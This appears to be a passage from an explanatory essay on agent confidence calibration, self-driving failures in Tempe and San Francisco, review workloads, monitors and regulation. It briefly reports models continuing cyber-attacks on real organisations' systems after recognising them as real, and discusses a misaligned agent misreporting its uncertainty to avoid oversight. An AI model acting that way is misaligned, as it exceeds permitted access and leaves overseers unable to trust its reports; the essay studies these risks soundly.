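Instead of quitting, an agent could state at each step how likely it is to complete the task, and its operator could choose the probability below which someone steps in. Language models are not good at this without training. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) tested agents that stated their confidence after working on questions with tools. The ECE was 0.45 on GPQA and 0.66 on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a much harder set of expert questions, and the AUROC was only about 0.6 on both.

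In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) tested an agent's predictions, made during a task, of its chance of success. The agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B, worked in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and completed about a fifth of them. After choosing its first action in each of 64 chores, the untrained agent put its chance of success at exactly 50%.

He then trained the agent with a reward like the one in RLCR. At each step, the agent states a confidence c that the whole attempt will succeed, and earns

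r = 1 − (c − Y)²

where Y is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. A confidence of 70% therefore earns 0.91 at every step of a successful attempt and 0.51 at every step of a failed one. The agent makes six attempts at each chore during training, which supplies both kinds of outcome for many chores. This reward suits agents because there may be many ways to complete a chore, so it is often unclear whether a single step was right.

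Hathidara tried four versions of this reward, each with an extra term that affected the spread of the confidence values. The table compares the untrained agent's results with the range across the four versions.

| Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, all steps | 0.419 | 0.053–0.115 |
| Brier score, all steps | 0.250 | 0.044–0.054 |
| AUROC, first step | 0.562 | 0.642–0.700 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 |
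| AUROC between chores, first three steps | 0.825 | 0.848–0.897 |
| AUROC between attempts at the same chore, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 |

The fall in ECE is less impressive than it looks, because an agent could achieve it just by stating low confidence at every step. Failed attempts go on for longer, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts. The untrained agent's average confidence was 47.5%, and training reduced it to between 8% and 16%. An agent that always stated 5.7% would have an ECE of about zero and a Brier score of 0.054, no worse than the weakest trained version's. Hathidara therefore treats AUROC as the evidence that the agent learned to tell success from failure.

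An agent's AUROC can rise because its confidence better separates easy chores from hard ones, or because it better separates successes from failures on the same chore. Suppose an agent succeeds in five of six attempts at an easy chore and one of six at a hard one, and always states 80% confidence on the easy chore and 20% on the hard one. Its AUROC over all twelve attempts is 0.83, but its confidence is the same for successes and failures on each chore. Its operator could use that confidence to decide which chores to give it, but not when to interrupt it.

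Similarly, the trained agent recognised earlier which chores it would probably fail, but was no better at recognising when an attempt at a given chore was going wrong. Hathidara had decided in advance to judge the method by comparing attempts at the same chore, and no version met that criterion. The change still helped to find reliable cases. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 56% to 66% led to success, up from 49%.

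In TextWorld, a set of text-based games, the trained agent got better at telling good attempts from bad ones in the first three steps, but the advantage disappeared over the whole game. Hathidara retrained the agent for TextWorld, so the result shows that the method works in a second environment but leaves open whether confidence learned in one carries over to the other.

As in CoinRun, an attempt that has gone on for a long time has probably failed. In a separate experiment with recorded attempts, a formula that used only the step number and the length of the output predicted failure better than the trained agent's confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.79 versus 0.68 in ALFWorld and 0.86 versus 0.72 in TextWorld. But within the first three steps, the step number alone predicted failure no better than chance, so it would not help with an early mistake that cannot be undone.

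### An agent calibrator on unseen tasks

Zhang and colleagues left the agent unchanged and trained a separate calibrator. After the agent finishes, their method summarises the token probabilities from every step in 48 numbers, which measure things like how much confidence varied within a step, how it changed between steps, and how high it was at the start and end. A linear formula converts these numbers into a probability that the agent succeeded, much as a probe does with activations. One version uses only the most useful of the 48 numbers.

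A simple formula suits agents because each training example is a whole task, which takes a lot of work to run and mark. With only 100 to 400 training examples, the formula had lower and steadier errors than neural networks given the same data.

To test transfer, the researchers trained the calibrator on one benchmark and applied it to others. The table compares this calibrator with one trained on the test benchmark itself. All figures are for the version that selects its features.

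| Trained on → tested on | ECE, transferred | ECE, trained on test benchmark | AUROC, transferred | AUROC, trained on test benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA → HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
| SimpleQA → GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro → StrategyQA | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.689 | 0.665 |
| MMLU-Pro → HLE | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |
| Seven benchmarks → GAIA | 0.118 | 0.142 | 0.647 | 0.686 |

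It was hard to predict how well a calibrator trained on one benchmark would work on another. The calibrator trained on SimpleQA worked well on HotpotQA, which also involves looking up facts, but badly on graduate-level science. The one trained on MMLU-Pro worked well on StrategyQA, although the two benchmarks cover different subjects. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because both benchmarks require short answers in a fixed format.

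The HLE result shows a clear gap between discrimination and calibration. The transferred calibrator ranked attempts as well as one trained on HLE, but its probabilities were off by an average of 50 percentage points. Kadavath and colleagues' trivia-trained model had the same problem on arithmetic, though less severely.

In the hardest test of transfer, the researchers trained a general calibrator on seven benchmarks and applied it to GAIA, a set of open-ended tasks that require planning and tool use. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.118, the lowest of any method they tried, compared with about 0.26 for calibrators trained on a narrower range of tasks. Training on varied tasks evidently made the probabilities more reliable on a new one.

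They are little help in judging individual tasks, however. The general calibrator's Brier score on GAIA was 0.245, only slightly better than the 0.25 it would get by giving every task a 50% chance of success. With an AUROC of 0.647, it would rank a failed task above a successful one about a third of the time. An operator could use it to estimate roughly how often the agent fails on such tasks, but would still have to check most of the results to find the failures. Because the calibrator uses token probabilities from the whole attempt, including the last step, its warning would come after the agent had let the wrong Alice Smith in.

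## What does this mean for deploying AI systems safely?

A safeguard can fail even when the warning comes in time. Software has to respond to the warning, someone may have to answer a request for help, and the fallback has to be safe wherever the system stops. Self-driving cars have the best-documented failures of this kind.

### A pedestrian the software kept reclassifying

In March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The table shows how the software then classified her.

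| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
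| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software used an object's earlier positions to predict its movement, but it discarded them whenever the object's classification changed. It never classified a woman walking across the road as a pedestrian, and after most changes in her classification it treated her as a new, stationary object.

The changing labels were a clear sign that the software could not identify what was ahead, but it had no rule for slowing down when this happened. When it finally detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it held off braking for one second. Uber had added the delay because it worried about false alarms. The car did not alert its human operator until the delay was over, and she had been looking down towards her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety practices among the contributing factors.

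The car had enough time to stop. Its software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and could build up to that at 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, a car travelling at 45 mph needs about 140 feet to stop, and the Uber car was 243 feet away 3.9 seconds before impact. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

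Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and their operators had occasionally encountered people crossing outside a crosswalk. The crash is therefore better evidence about how a system responds to uncertainty than about whether it can detect an unfamiliar situation. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) argue in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that engineers should judge the whole robot. How much a perception model's error matters depends on what the planner and the brakes then do, which a test of the model alone cannot measure.

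### When many cars ask for help at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm it is safe to go. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused "a concentrated spike" in these requests. A backlog formed, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

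Many cars therefore sent requests at about the same time, although Waymo did not give the number in its account. The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, reported almost 1,600 stoppages. Waymo told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The city's dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times, and emergency workers waited 53 minutes on one call, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

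Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose 20 remote workers can each answer two requests a minute, or 40 in total. On a normal day, cars send 10 requests a minute and nobody waits long. If an outage raises that to 100, the queue grows by 60 cars a minute. After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another 15 minutes. A company that planned for the average day would consider this four times the staff it needed, but they still couldn't keep up during the outage. Distribution shifts often cause surges like this because they change the inputs of every car in an area at the same time.

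Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. The stalled cars also blocked each other. An essay from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that clearing such a jam may mean moving particular cars first, which is hard if remote workers handle each car separately.

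Waymo can now tell its whole fleet about a regional outage, so that a car at a dark traffic light does not need to send a request, as its director of product management explained in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). One message can then replace thousands of separate requests. This is a good solution for power cuts, but the next event that causes uncertainty across a whole fleet may be one that nobody has prepared a message for.

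When an AI system asks a person for help, even a prompt answer can be wrong. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped near a school bus and asked a remote worker whether the bus had its signals on. The worker replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended, according to the NTSB, which opened an investigation. Nobody was hurt. The car was right to ask, so a test of its uncertainty alone would have counted this as a success.

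### Doubt in deployed agents

Language-model agents can also continue a task despite having doubts. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes misconfigured tests in which three models gained access to real organisations' systems after the company had told them they were in a simulation. Each model at some point considered or recognised that its targets were real, but only the newest stopped for that reason. Anthropic cautions that this was not a controlled comparison.

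Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 sessions from ordinary use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Asking is especially useful on complex tasks because people supervise them less closely. In separate data from Anthropic's customers, a person had some involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones.

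This suggests that the agent asks more questions when tasks are harder, but it is weak evidence about unfamiliar tasks. A long programming job can be complex and still resemble thousands of others in the training data. The agent most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may ask needless questions or ask at the wrong moments, and that product features may affect how often it stops. Another Claude model also did the classifying. The study does not measure how much more often the agent makes mistakes on complex tasks, so it cannot show whether doubling the rate of questions is enough.

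### Counting missed errors and reviews

A deployer can estimate how useful a warning signal is from three numbers: the system's error rate, the share of errors it flags, and the share of correct work it flags by mistake. Suppose a system completes 100,000 tasks and gets 2% wrong. It flags 70% of its errors and 5% of its correct work, and a person reviews everything it flags.

There are then 2,000 errors. The system flags 1,400 of them and misses 600. It also flags 4,900 (5%) of the 98,000 correct results, so people have to review 6,300 tasks.

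Now suppose the tasks change and the error rate rises to 10%. The system flags only 40% of its errors because it does not recognise many of the new ones. It still flags 5% of its correct work.

| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Errors flagged | 1,400 | 4,000 |
| Errors missed | 600 | 6,000 |
| Correct results flagged | 4,900 | 4,500 |
| Human reviews | 6,300 | 8,500 |
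| Share of reviews that find an error | 22% | 47% |
| Error rate in unflagged work | 0.6% | 6.6% |

Missed errors rise tenfold because the system makes five times as many errors and the share it misses doubles from 30% to 60%. The number of reviews rises by only 35%. If the system had continued to flag 70% of its errors, it would have missed 3,000 and people would have had to review 11,500 tasks. The weaker signal therefore keeps the reviewers' workload down when it should be rising fastest.

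The reviewers might even think the system had improved, because nearly half of the tasks they now receive contain an error, compared with about a fifth before. To see the problem, someone has to check work the system did not flag. In a random sample of 1,000 unflagged tasks, a reviewer would expect to find about 6 errors before the shift and 66 after. Checking this sample adds little to the 8,500 reviews, and it does not depend on the system recognising when it should be unsure.

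These figures also assume that reviewers never make mistakes, but the remote worker missed the school bus's signals. If reviewers missed one in ten flagged errors, another 140 errors would get through before the shift and 400 after it.

### Choosing where the safeguard sits

The design that takes the least extra work relies on the model to flag its own uncertainty, for example by stating its confidence or asking for help. The model can use details that an outside check would miss, such as two people in an address book having the same name. But whatever makes an answer wrong can also stop the model from flagging it. In CoinRun, the agents that ran past the coin may not have represented it internally at all, in which case they could not have been unsure about it.

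A separate monitor can avoid this if it has different information. Sinha and colleagues propose using data from the whole robot as it runs to predict whether its decisions are about to go wrong. Volvo had built a monitor of this general kind into the Tempe car, with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched both off while its own software was driving. The NTSB found that this removed a layer of protection, and Uber made both available again after the crash.

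In the example after the shift, suppose a monitor catches half of the 6,000 errors that the system misses and wrongly flags 5% of the remaining correct work. Missed errors fall to 3,000, but people have to review another 7,275 tasks (3,000 errors and 4,275 false alarms), so their workload nearly doubles to 15,775. If the monitor learned from the same data as the system and misses the same errors, it catches far fewer of them but still raises the false alarms. Plaut raises this problem for AI supervisors in general, since they can also generalise badly.

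Deployers can also limit where a system works and what it may do. Uber's software engaged only on roads the company had mapped. The company also ruled out motorways, speeds above 45 mph, heavy rain and snow, but it left the operators to enforce the weather limits. Limits like these protect against conditions someone has thought of, such as the snowy Boston street that a car from San Francisco might meet. They did not help in Tempe, because the crash happened on a permitted road in permitted weather.

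Limiting what an agent can do can work even if the model has no doubts. An agent that needs the owner's approval to unlock a door will not let in the wrong Alice Smith by itself. In Anthropic's data from its customers, 80% of agents' actions came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a need for human approval. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. If irreversible actions are that rare, requiring approval for each of them would add eight requests per 1,000 actions. But they are difficult to list, because deleting a folder, for example, may be harmless in one place and permanent in another.

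A more ambitious option is to build systems that track their uncertainty explicitly. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed one called "Scientist AI". According to the summary in the UK AI Security Institute's *Probabilistic Methods*, it would assign probabilities to many possible ordinary-language explanations of what it observes. People could then ask what the system itself believes, whereas today's language models may just answer as a person would. Its developers would also restrict its uses.

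The proposal changes how the system learns. Scientist AI would use methods such as generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which train a model to choose each option x with a probability proportional to its reward R(x):

P(x) = R(x) / Σ R(x′), summed over all options x′

Suppose two explanations fit the evidence, with rewards of 6 and 4. Ordinary reinforcement learning would push the model to give the first one every time. A GFlowNet would learn to give the first 60% of the time and the second 40%, so the model's uncertainty would still show in how often it gives each one.

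This approach addresses a cause of overconfidence, but it is still a research programme and deployers cannot use it yet. The Institute lists basic open problems, including what language to write the explanations in, how to keep them consistent, and how to check whether a trained GFlowNet has come close to the right probabilities. Such a system could also be confidently wrong if the true explanation were missing from the ones it considered, much like a KWIK learner whose hypotheses leave out the true one.

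### What regulators ask for

Regulators deal with unfamiliar inputs mainly by requiring companies to describe the conditions a system is intended for. The EU's AI Act (2024) will require providers of high-risk systems, once those duties take effect, to state each system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. The systems will also have to be as resilient as possible to errors and allow the people overseeing them to spot anomalies and intervene. But the Act does not explicitly require a model to recognise when an input falls outside the conditions its provider tested.

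Medical-device rules also centre on intended use. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration authorises a device for a stated use, and the manufacturer's labelling must include suitable directions and warnings. A diagnostic model can meet those requirements even if it can't detect that a scan came from an unsupported scanner.

In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency advised applicants to define the conditions in which a machine-learning component should work, monitor whether its inputs stay within them, and tell users when inputs fall outside those conditions. The guidance is not legally binding, and it covers systems that assist or work alongside people, not fully autonomous ones.

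Requiring a fallback may achieve little by itself, as self-driving cars show. From March 2018, Arizona required companies testing cars with nobody inside to declare that the cars could reach a "minimal risk condition" after a failure, for instance by stopping completely. The NTSB noted that the state had no process for checking these declarations, and that Uber did not have to make one because its car had an operator inside. Stopping is also not always low-risk, since stopped cars have blocked emergency vehicles in San Francisco. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the power cut showed a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance. For example, a rule could set a maximum waiting time that a company must meet even when most of its cars request help at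 once.

### Objections to relying on requests for help

Plaut argues that agents should ask for supervision when they are unsure, because people cannot watch every system all the time. The Tempe crash supports this point. The NTSB describes the operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. But someone called on only occasionally also needs time to understand the situation, and the Tempe operator got her first alert 0.2 seconds before impact.

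Plaut accepts that asking for help could become unworkable if each supervisor has too many agents to look after. He argues that nobody should deploy agents in high-stakes settings without being able to supervise them at least partially, and that agents should act cautiously until help arrives, perhaps by doing nothing. This is a reasonable principle, but Waymo's experience in San Francisco shows that it needs to specify how much supervision is enough. Waymo could supervise its cars on most days, but on the day it could not, the cars' inaction was part of the problem.

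Profit may also lead companies to deploy agents they cannot supervise. Plaut expects this and gives it as his reason for studying agents that abstain without outside help. However, the theory behind this approach assumes a fallback that is always safe and a reliable measure of unfamiliarity. Commercial pressure can also weaken existing safeguards. Every false alarm wastes time or money, while the errors a less sensitive flag misses may not appear for months. Uber introduced its one-second delay in response to false alarms. Waymo also wants its cars to cross dark junctions "more decisively", which may well be justified, since they had already crossed thousands.

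The hardest objection is that a misaligned agent, one with goals its developers did not intend, would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. Plaut agrees, but he proposes using requests for help in training, where the aim is to produce an agent that is unsure of its true objective and therefore has a reason to ask. He does not propose them as a way to catch a misaligned agent after deployment.

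The coffee robot illustrates that reason. Suppose that pushing the vase aside scores 1 point if the vase is worthless and −10 if it is precious, while leaving it alone scores 0. If the robot assigns a 30% probability to the vase being precious, pushing has an expected score of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3. If asking the owner first loses 0.1 points, asking has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, because the robot will push only if the owner says that the vase is worthless. Asking is therefore its best option. If the robot is instead certain that the vase is worthless, the expected score is 1 for pushing and 0.9 for asking, so it pushes.

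Plaut's reply therefore depends on training that leaves the agent unsure about its goal when it should be. A deployer cannot rely on the agent's answers to confirm that the training worked, since an agent with the wrong goal could give the same answers as one with the right goal. Random checks of unflagged work and limits on irreversible actions help because neither requires the agent to report its doubts honestly.
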